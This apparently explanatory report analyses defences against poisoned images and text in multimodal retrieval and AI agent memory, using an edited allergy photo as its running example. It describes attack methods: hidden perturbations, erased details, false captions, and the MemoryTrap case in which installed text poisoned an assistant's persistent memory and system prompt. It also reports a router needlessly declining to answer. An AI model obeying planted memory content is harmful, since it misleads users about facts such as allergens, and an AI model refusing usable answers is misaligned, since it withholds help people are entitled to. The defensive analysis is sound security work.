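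No published study seems to have tested re-encoding in a retrieval system. Liang and colleagues tried a forensic detector, a caption check and retrieving more images against their edited pictures, but not compression, blur or diffusion. Testing these would take little effort. It would mean running the 180 edited pictures and their originals through each treatment and counting how often the model gives the attacker's answer and how often it gives the correct one.

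The closest evidence comes from *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), which adds visible text to pictures to mislead models that judge whether they are AI-generated. On 100 real and 100 generated images, JPEG compression and shrinking made the attack more successful. The models also began to misjudge pictures without added text, so the paper attributes the increase to weaker visual evidence in general. Large, clear text survived compression and shrinking better than the subtle signs the models needed to judge correctly.

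Something similar could happen with the noodles. Compressing the photo won't restore peanuts that someone has erased, and heavy compression may smooth away crushed peanuts that are visible in an unedited photo. The assistant will then tell the nephew that the photo shows no peanuts.

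## Limiting what one retrieved image can do to the answer

The noodle photo with its peanuts erased can pass every check covered so far. Its hash still matches, its caption fits, and compression doesn't bring the peanuts back. Some false images will therefore reach the model, and a system can try to limit how much any one of them changes the answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem in text-only systems, where defences based on detection had a negligible effect on most types of attack, and hybrid defences did better but only partly reduced the damage.

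### Training the retriever to rank false images lower

A perturbed image ranks high because the encoder is too sensitive to its hidden pattern. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder to be less sensitive. The method freezes the encoder's weights and adds a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, at every layer. Each layer processes its vectors as if they were extra words or image patches, and the encoder then drops them. Early layers get one vector each, middle layers two and late layers four, because the late layers do most of the matching between pictures and text. The vectors add less than 1% to the encoder's size.

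Training alternates between two steps:

1. A simulated attacker perturbs an ordinary picture and pairs it with false text, so that the current encoder ranks the pair as high as possible for a given question.
2. The defender adjusts the soft prompts so that the genuine document $d^+$ scores higher than the false pair and other unrelated documents.

The main quantity that the defender minimises is

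$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{d \in \mathcal{N}} e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity to the question $q$, $\mathcal{N}$ holds the false and unrelated documents, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the scores count. It is small when the genuine document clearly wins. A further penalty keeps the embeddings of clean items close to their original positions. The attacker prepares new pairs at every step, so the encoder can't simply memorise one set of false items.

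These are the results without the defence and with it:

| Attack and question set | False item in the top three | Attacker's answer | Same answer as with a clean collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | 88.1% → 7.0% | 81.2% → 6.7% | 17.7% → 93.2% |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | 88.8% → 5.4% | 62.7% → 4.4% | 39.8% → 95.4% |
| Globalized MM-PoisonRAG, WebQA | 94.0% → 0.6% | 87.0% → 0.6% | 14.7% → 80.2% |
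| Clean-label Poisoned-MRAG, InfoSeek | 100% → 18% | 60% → 12% | 30% → 70% |

Only PoisonedEye resembles the attack used in training, so the last two rows are the better test. Liu, Lai and colleagues report that false items ranked first 18% of the time on InfoSeek, although they also write that the rate was in single digits on all four benchmarks. The InfoSeek percentages are consistent with a sample of 100 questions, which would put the true rate between about 11% and 27%. Even with the defence, 20% to 30% of answers on WebQA and InfoSeek differed from the clean ones.

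The average time per question on Places365 rose from 3.60 to 6.67 seconds, though the paper calls the added delay negligible. RoCLIP, a competing defence that re-ranks results by how well each image fits its caption, took 11.06 seconds. Three extra seconds is a lot for an encoder that grew by less than 1%. This may be because the test embedded documents again at question time, as parts of the paper describe. If so, a system that stored the new embeddings in advance should avoid most of the delay.

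A more serious limit is that the generator in these tests receives the captions of the retrieved items but not their pictures. The false answer therefore comes from text, and the picture only helps to get the text retrieved. The defence works because a perturbed picture has an artificially high similarity to the question. On Places365, training lowered the mean similarity of false items from 0.68 to 0.53, but that of clean items only from 0.67 to 0.64. An edited photo of the noodles is naturally similar to the question, since it really does show noodles near the office. An encoder that ranked it much lower would probably rank the true photo much lower too.

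It is also unclear how well the finished encoder would resist an attacker who has a copy of it and designs images specifically to mislead it.

### Retrieving more images

A system can also fetch three pictures instead of one, so that the others might outweigh a false one. Liang and colleagues tested this with their edited pictures, using 180 cases in which the false picture ranked first among 30,000 everyday photos. On average, the six generators gave the attacker's answer in 70.6% of cases with one picture and 63.1% with three. The drop ranged from 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

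This is a weak test of whether more evidence helps, because the two extra pictures were probably irrelevant to the question. The collection seems to have contained no true photo of the same subject, so nothing in the results could contradict the false one. In Ha and colleagues' WebQA test, where a true item often accompanied the false one, the generator gave the attacker's answer much less often. The attacks differ too much to compare directly, but a second picture seems likely to help mainly when it shows the same subject.

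The user's memory has only one picture of that lunch. Fetching four photos instead of one would add photos of the pizza, the office lobby and the dog, none of which shows what was on the noodles. In a shared collection, an attacker can respond to larger retrieval by planting more items. Poisoned-MRAG planted five false pairs when the system retrieved only three.

Each extra picture also adds tokens, the units that models process and providers charge for. In *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026), adding one picture to five text passages raised GPT-4o-mini's average use from 620 to 3,412 tokens per question. Other models count a picture's tokens differently, but three pictures will usually cost noticeably more than one.

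### Answering from each item separately

A generator that reads all the retrieved items together can let one false item influence how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG, a defence for text that Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the items apart. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and the system then combines the answers. With a simple vote as the method of combining, the procedure is:

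1. Fetch $k$ items.
2. Ask the question $k$ times, showing the model one item each time.
3. Set aside the replies that say the item doesn't contain the answer.
4. Return the answer with the most votes, or none if the vote is too close.

A vote puts a hard limit on the attacker. Suppose that without an attack the leading answer would get $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$. An attacker who replaces $m$ of the items can at most take $m$ votes from the leader and give them to the runner-up, so the result can't change if

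$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

If five photos all show peanuts, the margin is 5, and the answer stays the same even if two of them are replaced with false photos. If only one photo shows the noodles, the margin is 1, and replacing that photo can change the answer. Isolation therefore protects an answer best when many photos support it, and gives no protection when the user took only one.

The votes also have to be independent. A restaurant's edited photo might appear on its own site, on a review page and in a screenshot. Counting these as three votes would give one source three times the influence. Answering from each item separately also works badly when a question needs several items at once, as in Lumer and colleagues' earnings-call test, where questions required both a transcript passage and a slide.

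The system has to make $k$ model calls instead of one, but the delay need not grow in proportion, because the calls can run in parallel and the model still processes each item only once. Qian's defence also repeats its work for each memory, and running the repeats in parallel cut the added delay from 6.5 to 1.8 seconds.

IRAG, which Luo and colleagues presented in 2026, isolates retrieved image-text pairs. Liang and colleagues say this is meant to reduce the influence of false text. According to Liu, Lai and colleagues, IRAG also tests whether each image matches its text and separates out hazardous items, but it needs several redundant references for every question and does extra work at question time. Neither account gives IRAG's running time, and Liang and colleagues didn't test it against their edited pictures. An edited photo with an accurate caption would pass the matching test, so any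 protection would have to come from the other references.

### Choosing between sources

A system may also decide which kind of evidence to believe for each question. Eletter and colleagues built a benchmark for this, QIMG-7, with 110 questions from four sets. Fifty cover varied topics, such as the Palace of Versailles, and the rest include requests for short biographies. All the questions call for answers of several sentences.

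Each question appears in 16 conditions, which combine true or false text with a true image or one of seven kinds of false image. The false images include true pictures with false captions, pictures of the wrong subject, edited scenes and pictures with a false claim written across them. The benchmark gives the text and image directly to the model, so it doesn't test whether an attacker can get them retrieved.

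For every condition, the model writes three candidate answers: one with no evidence, one with five text passages, and one with the passages and an image. The last is plain fusion, the normal practice in multimodal RAG. Eletter and colleagues call their method for choosing among the candidates source-aware trust resolution. Its best version, Field-Selector, works as follows:

1. A language model receives the question, the passages, the image's title and caption, and all three answers. It doesn't receive the image itself.
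2. It rates the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious, and proposes which answer to use.
3. If it didn't rate the text trustworthy, the system returns the answer written without evidence.
4. Otherwise the system follows the proposal, and falls back on the answer without evidence if the proposal is missing or unclear.

The model also rates the reliability of the image, but the final rule doesn't use that rating.

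A model acting as judge scored every answer against trusted evidence, giving 1 for supported, 0.5 for partly supported, 0.25 for uncertain and 0 for unsupported. The balanced score is the average of the results with true text and with false text. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, including that of judge, the results were:

| Method | True text | False text | Balanced | Model calls | Cost per 1,000 questions |
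|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 | 1 | $0.08 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 | 1 | $0.15 |
| Plain fusion | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 | 1 | $0.56 |
| Answer-Consensus | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 | 3 | $0.79 |
| Cascaded Router | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.794 | 5 | $1.04 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 | 2 | $0.23 |
| Soft-Conductor | 0.875 | 0.732 | 0.804 | 5 | $1.26 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 | 4 | $1.14 |

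Answer-Consensus, a simple version of RobustRAG's idea, picks whichever of three candidate answers is worded most like the other two. It did no better than plain fusion, probably because two of the candidates rely on the same passages, so false text in them counts twice. The result is only weak evidence about RobustRAG itself, which isolates single items, whereas Answer-Consensus isolates kinds of evidence.

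The Cascaded Router first checks whether to use the evidence at all, then whether to include the image. Soft-Conductor resembles Field-Selector but can also write a new answer from the parts it rates as reliable.

TextTrust is a much simpler gate that receives no information about the image. It uses the text-only answer if the passages seem trustworthy and the answer produced without evidence if they don't. Its balanced score is 1.5 points below Field-Selector's on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 3.6), and it costs about a fifth as much.

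Field-Selector needs three more model calls than a single answer does, and the Cascaded Router and Soft-Conductor each need four more. Eletter and colleagues estimated costs from token counts and didn't measure delay. The three candidates could be generated in parallel, but the model that chooses among them can't start until all three are ready.

The balanced score gives equal weight to questions with true text and questions with false text. If the share with false text is $f$, plain fusion scores about $0.908 - 0.418f$ and Field-Selector about $0.881 - 0.130f$. The two are equal when $f$ is roughly 9%. Below that share, plain fusion would have a slightly higher expected score and use half as much compute, although its lead on questions with true text could be due to chance.

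The false passages may also have been unusually easy to spot. TextTrust rejected them for every question. A model rewrote the passages separately, changing at least two facts in each, so the five could contradict one another. If an attacker repeated one consistent lie, it might be harder to detect.

### A router is only as good as its judge

Eletter and colleagues repeated the tests with three other models, each of which wrote the answers and also judged the evidence. These are the scores for plain fusion and then for Field-Selector:

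| Model | True text | False text | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.908 → 0.881 | 0.490 → 0.751 | 0.699 → 0.816 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.880 → 0.861 | 0.504 → 0.709 | 0.692 → 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.845 → 0.611 | 0.287 → 0.607 | 0.566 → 0.609 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.633 → 0.748 | 0.376 → 0.255 | 0.505 → 0.501 |

Routing failed on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. With false text, Field-Selector lowered the model's score by 12 points, and the Cascaded Router lowered it by about as much. Qwen2.5-VL-7B avoided most of the damage from false text but lost 23 points when the text was true. These are small or older models, and a newer one may judge evidence better, but a company would have to test its own model before relying on it to choose.

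*VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains this ability into the model instead of relying on a prompt. The model writes an explicit analysis of each retrieved item before it answers. The training method divides this long output into parts so that it can reward the good ones separately. Writing these analyses should make each answer slower and more expensive.

The scores in QIMG-7 depend on a judge as well. Six other models rescored a sample of 512 answers, and all ranked Field-Selector above plain fusion. One person checked 96 answers and agreed with the original judge on 81% of them. The ranking of these two methods therefore seems reliable, though the exact scores vary a lot between judges.

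### False text did more damage than false images

QIMG-7 also challenges the idea that stored images deserve special attention. Its paired conditions make it possible to change only the image or only the text:

| Method | Both true | Only the image false | Only the text false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.479 |
| Cascaded Router | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.744 |
| Field-Selector | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.766 |
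| Soft-Conductor | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.719 |

False images changed the scores by at most 2.6 points, and scores rose slightly for three of the four methods. False text lowered them by 9.3 to 42.4 points. When the text was false, adding a false image did not lower plain fusion's score further. Its score averaged 0.491 across the seven kinds with a false image, compared with 0.479 with a true one.

The routing decisions fit this result. Field-Selector protects users from false images largely by leaving images out. When the text was true, it used the text-only answer in 74.9% of cases and the answer with the image in 6.0%. When the text was false, it never used the answer with the image. In a separate test on one question set, removing the image reliability rating from the prompt lowered the balanced score by less than one point, while removing the text reliability rating lowered it by 11.5 points.

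For a system that answers general factual questions from illustrated articles, this is a good reason to put most of the effort into checking text. The metadata attack by Edemacu and Shokri also supports this priority, because it worked without altering any pixels.

But images have little chance to affect the answers in this benchmark. Eletter and colleagues say that their questions rely mainly on text, and that tasks such as identifying objects or interpreting charts may need checks that use the pixels. GPT-4o-mini also scored 0.77 with no evidence, so it often had knowledge that could counter a false image. The amounts of false evidence differed too, with five passages in one case and one image in the other.

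Some of the false images may also have been ineffective. Two annotators checked 56 of them. One found that 73% conveyed a false fact and the other found that 82% did, and each considered only 66% believable.

One example suggests that plain fusion can repeat a claim from an image when the retrieved text doesn't help answer the question. The request was for a biography of William Post, and most of the passages were about something else. The image included a written claim that he had invented the microwave oven, and plain fusion's answer repeated this.

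Liang and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which the questions were about visible details and the generator received pictures without any text. Even when three pictures were retrieved, the false one led the generator to give the attacker's answer in 63.1% of cases. The two studies are compatible if a false image does most harm when it is the only evidence for the answer, but neither varied how much the answer depends on the image.

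A company can find out which case is closer to its own by answering a sample of real questions with and without the retrieved images. If the answers hardly change, false images can't be doing much harm. If many answers get worse without images, as the allergy answer would, the results from QIMG-7 are not very reassuring.

### Trust scores for whoever stored the item

Instead of judging each item, a system can keep a record of how reliable its source has been. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory that several AI agents share, with a trust score for each agent that writes to it. Every signal about an agent's behaviour changes its score $t$:

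$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \frac{\delta}{1 + 0.01\,n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of signals so far, so the score changes more slowly as the history grows. The value of $\delta$ is +0.01 for a consistent entry, −0.02 for an entry that contradicts others, and −0.03 for flagged content. If the score falls below 0.3, the agent can no longer write or delete. The system also records which agent created each memory and who changed it later, which lets someone find everything a bad agent stored.

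In a simulation with 200 operations per agent, honest agents ended with a score of 0.945, while an agent that planted false memories ended with 0.048. A third kind of agent behaved well for 100 operations and then planted false memories, which lowered its score from 0.902 to 0.249. No honest agent lost its access. The evidence is limited because Bhardwaj generated the memories from text templates about software and included no images. The simulation also used a different formula from the design, with a starting score of 0.667 instead of 1.0.

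The published formula reacts slowly. An agent starting with a score of 1.0 would have to store 42 contradictory entries before losing access, or 84 if it had first stored 100 good entries, assuming that the score can't exceed 1. The largest penalty for a single signal is 0.03, but many of the image attacks need only one false picture per question.

If an edited photo is the only record of a lunch, it conflicts with no other record and may even count in the agent's favor as consistent. Each memory keeps the score its agent had when it was written, so false entries written while the agent was trusted keep a good rating unless someone reviews them.

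Source scores make more sense for a shopping site, where each seller supplies many pictures and customers complain about the misleading ones. In a personal memory, nearly all the photos come from the same honest user, so a photo that a faulty app altered before upload would get the same score as the rest. Source scores need little compute, since the system updates them without any model calls.

### When to abstain or ask the user

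Field-Selector falls back on answering from parametric knowledge. This works for Versailles, but an assistant that distrusts the noodle photo can only guess from what such dishes usually contain. For private facts, the assistant has to say it doesn't know or ask the user.

Whether to answer depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, $L$ the harm from a wrong one and $A$ the cost of asking. Answering is worthwhile when $(1-p)L < A$, which means

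$$p > 1 - \frac{A}{L}$$

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as an unnecessary question, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. If a wrong answer is a thousand times as bad, it should be more than 99.9% sure, and even a thousand may be too low for a serious allergy. None of the methods above produces a probability that reliable. Eletter and colleagues recommend calibrated abstention, but they didn't build it. A system that used it would decline to answer when its confidence was too low, and its confidence levels would match how often it is right.

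The two possible answers about the noodles also require different amounts of trust in the photo. If it shows peanuts, the assistant can tell the nephew to avoid the dish even if the photo may be unreliable, because he would only miss a meal if it were wrong. If it shows no peanuts, the assistant shouldn't conclude that the dish is safe. It can report what the photo shows, explain that this doesn't establish the ingredients, and suggest asking the restaurant.

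A question to the user should be about the fact itself. She may remember whether the noodles had peanuts on top, but she probably can't tell whether a photo is genuine. It may be better to ask before showing her the photo, since an edited picture could influence what she remembers. For public facts, an independent source will often be more useful than the user.

A standard instruction to admit uncertainty isn't enough. The prompt in QIMG-7 included an instruction to express uncertainty if the evidence was unreliable or conflicting, but plain fusion still lost more than 40 points with false text. DSPrompt's test prompt allowed the model to report insufficient context only if no retrieved document was relevant. False items are usually relevant, so that instruction rarely applies to them.

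A system can also be too cautious. In one QIMG-7 case, the passages contained usable information about the accounting firm Ernst & Young, but the image's caption was about a competitor. Soft-Conductor declined to answer, while plain fusion gave a summary that the judge fully accepted. An attacker can exploit a system that abstains too easily. The universal attack by Shereen and colleagues was designed to make the generator refuse every question, and a planted image that merely creates a conflict could have the same effect on a cautious system.

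Research on robots and other agents that act on live camera images has found the same problem. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on scenes with written signs, some helpful, such as a notice that a microwave is out of use, and some misleading. Six existing defences caused agents to miss many helpful signs. A design that separated perception from the decision and judged each sign's reliability in context preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. These agents could compare a sign with the scene around it and the user's current instruction. An assistant with one old photo of a lunch has much less to compare it with, so it will have to ask the user more often.

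## Combining the checks: order, false alarms and delay

If the system runs its checks when a photo arrives and records what each one finds, an assistant can later ask the user fewer and better questions. The checks must run in an order where no step destroys what a later one needs.

### From upload to retrieval

1. Save the uploaded file exactly as it arrived, compute its hash, and record when and through which channel it came in.
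2. Validate any credential in that file and note the signer, the date and any recorded edits. A forensic detector, if the system has one, also runs here.
3. Make a working copy by shrinking the picture to the size the models will receive and re-encoding it.
4. Have a vision model caption the working copy. If the budget allows a second call, caption the original too and compare the captions.
5. Compare the captions with the text that came with the picture. If they conflict, ask the user while she still remembers the meal.
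6. Store each result next to the image, with the version of the model or tool that produced it.
7. At retrieval, confirm that the hashes still match and that nobody has revoked the certificate. Then give the generator the working copy and decide how far to rely on it.

Saving and validating come first because a credential covers exact bytes. Suppose the system compressed the noodle photo on arrival and validated the result. Compression turns the bytes $b$ into different bytes $b'$, so

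$$h(b') \neq h(b)$$

and the validator reports a mismatch with the hash in the manifest. The system has then thrown away its evidence that the photo was genuine. Validating first loses nothing, because it only reads the file. The faint traces that a forensic detector looks for also survive best in the original.

Re-encoding comes before captioning, because a caption written from a perturbed photo carries the error into every later text comparison. Bouzidi and colleagues tested defences before captioning, before storage and at retrieval, and reached the same conclusion from a small sample.

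Keeping both the original and the working copy of each photo takes little extra space. For 100,000 photos of 3 MB each, the originals need 300 GB, and working copies of 0.3 MB add 30 GB. The system should also hash the working copies and the captions, because the generator reads the working copy, and an intruder can swap that copy while leaving the original intact.

Storing each check's result separately is more useful than storing a single trust score. If a camera maker revokes its certificates, the system can update that one field for the affected photos. If researchers find a weakness in one captioning model, the system can recaption only the images that model described. Bhardwaj's memory system already keeps this kind of history for text entries, including the protocol each one arrived through. An image's history would also need the results of steps 2 to 5.

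At retrieval, the system can pass these results to whichever model chooses between sources. Eletter and colleagues' resolver works without the pixels, so adding "the original and the working copy gave different captions" to its input would give it some evidence about the pixels without another image call.

### Which check answers which question

"Faithful record" covered four questions, and the checks divide unevenly among them:

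| Check | Unchanged since storage? | From the claimed source? | Models read what a person sees? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash recorded at storage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Content Credentials | Yes, and back to signing | Identifies the signer | Rules out perturbations added after signing | No, though a recorded edit is a warning |
| Forensic detector | No | No | No | Weak evidence of editing |
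| Original compared with working copy | No | No | Partly | No |
| Image compared with its text | No | No | Partly, if a person wrote the text | Can expose a contradiction |
| Fact-check or comparison with other images | No | No | Partly | Can expose a false detail about a public subject |
| Trust score of the source | No | No | No | Weak evidence |
| Asking the user | No | Sometimes | Yes, if she reads the model's description | Only if she remembers |

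A hash, which takes little compute, nearly solves the problem in the first column. No check has a plain "yes" in the last column. Several can find a reason to doubt a picture, but a picture that passes them may still be false.

The table also suggests which checks to leave out. A company whose own cameras sign every picture gets a lot from credentials and may not need trust scores. A personal assistant that mostly receives unsigned photos gets more from comparing captions and asking the user.

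### Ten false images among 100,000

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a collection of 100,000 images contains 10 false ones, and a check catches 80% of false images while wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate ones:

$$0.80 \times 10 = 8 \qquad\qquad 0.05 \times 99{,}990 \approx 5{,}000$$

Only about one in 626 flagged images is false. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 83 hours to find eight false images, and two more would remain in the collection. A flag is still some evidence, since it multiplies the odds that an image is false by 16 (0.80 divided by 0.05), but the odds stay low because so few images are false. For half of the flagged images to be false, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. Qian's detector and the audits by Ha and colleagues have false positive rates hundreds of times higher.

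False alarms also affect ordinary questions. If the system fetches three legitimate images and the check's errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

With ten images it is about 40%. If false images come up no more often than others, about 0.03% of questions retrieve one, and the check removes it in 0.024% of all questions. A system that discards whatever the check flags would therefore remove a legitimate image from roughly 600 questions for each question it protects. That ratio would be lower if an attacker targeted popular questions, but it would have to fall a long way before automatic deletion made sense for everyday questions.

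Assuming independence is probably unrealistic here too. A check that compares pictures with captions tends to reject photos with vague captions, and it rejects the same photos every time. Fewer than 14% of questions may then lose an image, but a user whose lunch photo is rejected loses it whenever she asks about it.

For these reasons, the system should usually change how it uses a flagged image, and should delete the image only when it has better evidence. The assistant can look for a second source, mention the doubt, or ask the user.

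### Why detection rates don't multiply

Adding a second check seems like an obvious improvement. Suppose it has the same rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently:

| Rule | False images flagged, of 10 | Legitimate images flagged | Share of flagged images that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 8 | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| Flag if either check does | 9.6 | 9,749 | 0.10% |
| Flag only if both do | 6.4 | 250 | 2.5% |

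Both lower rows depend on the word "independently". The general rule for two checks $A$ and $B$ is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

The last term is often much larger than $B$'s overall miss rate, because pictures that get past one check tend to get past the other too.

If 100 false images are half perturbed and half edited, and each of three checks catches 80% of the perturbed ones and none of the edited ones, then each check catches 40 images and misses 60%. Together the checks can't catch more than 50, because none of them detects edited images, and a fourth check of the same kind would add almost nothing. A company that multiplied the miss rates would get 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, and wrongly expect to catch 78 images.

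A second check may add very little on edited images. Liang and colleagues' forensic detector blocked 7 of 180 pictures, and their caption check blocked 41. If both tests used the same pictures, together they blocked between 41 and 48, or 23% to 27%.

Attackers increase the overlap on purpose when they test candidate images against the whole path and plant only one that passes.

False alarms overlap as well. A dark, blurry photo with a vague caption may fail the caption comparison and give different readings before and after re-encoding. If a legitimate image that fails one check has a 50% chance of failing the other, the rule that requires both flags would mark 2,500 legitimate images, ten times the number in the table.

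Measuring how well the checks work together requires running all of them on the same images, both false and legitimate, and counting the combined results separately for perturbed, edited and mislabelled pictures. None of the studies covered here did this for a complete path.

### Paying at upload or at every retrieval

Let $N$ be the number of stored images, $Q$ the number of questions, $k$ the images retrieved for each, and $c_w$ and $c_r$ the processing time per image for a write-time and a read-time check. The totals are

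$$C_{\text{write}} = N c_w \qquad\qquad C_{\text{read}} = Q\,k\,c_r$$

When the check takes equally long in both places, the read-time version uses less processing until the system has made $N$ retrievals. Two invented cases with a one-second check and three images per question show how much this varies:

| | Company knowledge base | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | 100,000 | 5,000 |
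| Questions per day | 2,000 | 4 |
| Checking every image once | 28 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Checking at each retrieval, per day | 1.7 hours | 12 seconds |
| Time until the read-time total is larger | 17 days | 14 months |

Checking at upload clearly takes less processing for the company, but it looks wasteful for the personal assistant, because most photos may never be retrieved. The choice also affects how long the user waits. A write-time check can finish long before anyone asks a question, while a read-time check delays the answer by $k c_r$ seconds if the images are checked one after another, or about $c_r$ if they are checked in parallel.

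How much the user minds the delay from a check depends on how fast the rest of the system is. In Bhardwaj's memory system, a search took a median of 10.6 milliseconds among 100 text entries and 1.17 seconds among 5,000, without the optional faster index. Adding a one-second check would make retrieval take about a hundred times as long with 100 entries, but not quite twice as long with 5,000.

A third option is to check an image the first time a question retrieves it and save the result. If $U$ is the number of different images that questions retrieve, the total is $U c_r$, which can't exceed the total for checking at every retrieval. This option suits a large archive that people rarely search. It works for captioning and re-encoding, but works badly for credentials, which may have expired by then, and for asking the user, who may have forgotten the meal.

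Some checks can't be done at upload, such as checking for later revocation or inspecting a detail that becomes relevant only once a question is asked. A practical system would run all the general checks once at upload, repeat only the hash and revocation checks at retrieval, since these take little compute, and save extra model calls for questions where a wrong answer would matter. A company should also plan for another $N c_w$ whenever it replaces its captioning model.

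### What OWASP recommends

The best-known security guidance for these systems comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for agents, the work of more than 100 contributors, which includes Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06). OWASP (2026) has since announced a new edition of its separate Top 10 for language-model applications. That list still includes data poisoning and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

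The previous edition's entry on embeddings, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, gives four pieces of advice that apply to stored pictures:

- Separate the data of different users and groups, and enforce the separation in the database.
- Validate incoming data, audit the collection regularly, and accept data only from trusted and verified sources.
- Tag and classify items, especially when combining sources.
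- Keep detailed logs of retrieval that nobody can alter.

The OWASP entry never mentions images. In its main example, an applicant hides instructions in a CV as white text on a white background, and OWASP advises using text extraction that ignores formatting and detects hidden content. That would find the white text, but it wouldn't detect that someone had erased the peanuts from a photo. The advice to accept only verified sources suits a system that stores images from a hospital's scanner better than it suits a personal assistant.

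Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* adds expiry dates for memories and cryptographic integrity checks. Expiry limits how long a false photo can do harm and also removes outdated restaurant photos. Integrity checks can start too late, a problem with all stored hashes. RAND's *Data Provenance* cites the start-up Clean Lab's observation that origin tracking typically begins when a system takes data in, and by then a malicious app may already have altered the picture.

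A text-based case shows why it matters where a system puts its memories. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A developer copied a software project and let the assistant install the packages the project needed. Malicious text from that installation reached the assistant's persistent memory and, through it, the system prompt, which contains the instructions a model treats as most authoritative. The effect lasted across sessions, projects and restarts. After Cisco reported the vulnerability, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

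The same fix makes sense for images. Suppose a system turns the edited lunch photo into the line "the noodle place near the office is nut-free" and adds it to a user profile that goes into every prompt. The photo then influences answers even when it isn't retrieved. Keeping such lines among the retrieved evidence, with a link to the photo, at least makes it possible to question them.

OWASP also has a reference tool for ASI06, called Agent Memory Guard, which screens what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. According to *Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory (OWASP)*, it compares hashes for entries that should never change and looks for injected instructions, leaked secrets, changes to protected entries and unusual sizes. None of these checks examines what a picture shows. The tests described in Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* used 40 hand-picked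 attack samples, a small basis for estimating how much the tool would catch. The way the tool responds to detections is more useful here. A policy assigns each finding one of four actions (allow, redact, quarantine or block), the tool logs every decision, and an operator can use snapshots to return the memory to an earlier state.

### Removing a false image and everything derived from it

Since no path catches every false image, the system also needs a way to recover when someone discovers one later. Deleting the photo isn't enough, because captions, replies and summaries based on it may remain in storage.

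The system first quarantines the photo, which means it stops retrieving the photo but keeps the file. It keeps the file because an investigator may need it and because, given the base rates above, most alarms will be false. The system can restore a quarantined image in seconds.

The next step is to find what the photo affected, which requires two kinds of record made in advance. Derivation links connect each caption, fact or summary to the items it came from, so following them from the photo gives a list of suspect memories. A retrieval log records which answers had the photo among their evidence. The photo may not have changed those answers, so the system can rerun each question without it and compare. Users should get a correction if their answer changes, starting with answers about health or money.

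Logs have to be kept long enough to trace which answers used a false image. Bhardwaj's system records each time an agent recalls a memory, but it keeps individual events for at most 30 days and only aggregate statistics after that. If the user noticed the false photo two months after asking about the allergy, the log would no longer show that the answer had used it. Keeping logs longer reduces privacy, since they show what someone asked and when. One compromise is to keep only the image and answer identifiers for longer, and to delete them when the user deletes the conversation.

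With derivation links, the system can then delete memories that rest only on the false photo and rewrite those that also have other support. Without links, the operator may have to roll the whole memory back to a snapshot. If the photo arrived three weeks ago and the assistant stores 20 entries a day, a rollback removes about 420 entries to get rid of perhaps five affected ones. The snapshot must also predate the upload, so one from last week would still contain the false photo, even if it is labelled "known-good".

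A deleted image can come back, for instance when a knowledge base imports the same web page again. Blocking the file's hash stops exact copies but not recompressed ones. Blocking everything with a similar fingerprint would stop more copies but probably also keep out the true original. When a new image closely matches a deleted one, a person should review it or the system should compare the two pictures.

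### The noodle photo, perturbed and then edited

In the first version, malicious software on the phone adds a hidden pattern before upload that makes models read the noodles as fruit. The system saves the file and its hash and finds no credential, so nothing looks wrong yet. The model then captions the original as sliced fruit and the working copy as noodles with chopped nuts. Because the captions conflict, the assistant asks the user what she ate. She answers, "Noodles with peanuts," and the system stores her reply and marks the photo as unreliable. When she asks about her nephew three weeks later, the assistant uses her written reply instead of the photo and tells her that he shouldn't eat the dish.

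If the attacker prepared the pattern to survive compression, both captions may describe fruit. "Lunch at the new place near the office" fits fruit as well as noodles, so the text comparison shows no conflict either. The user may correct the assistant when it compliments her on a healthy fruit bowl. If she doesn't, her question provides one more clue, because it is about noodles while the retrieved photo appears to show fruit. The assistant should point out the mismatch and ask her about it, not tell her that fruit is safe for someone with a peanut allergy.

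In the second version, the phone's clean-up tool has erased the peanuts. If a manifest records the edit, the assistant has a reason to doubt the toppings shown. Without one, the photo passes every check, because the hash matches, both captions mention noodles and vegetables, and the user's message is consistent with them.

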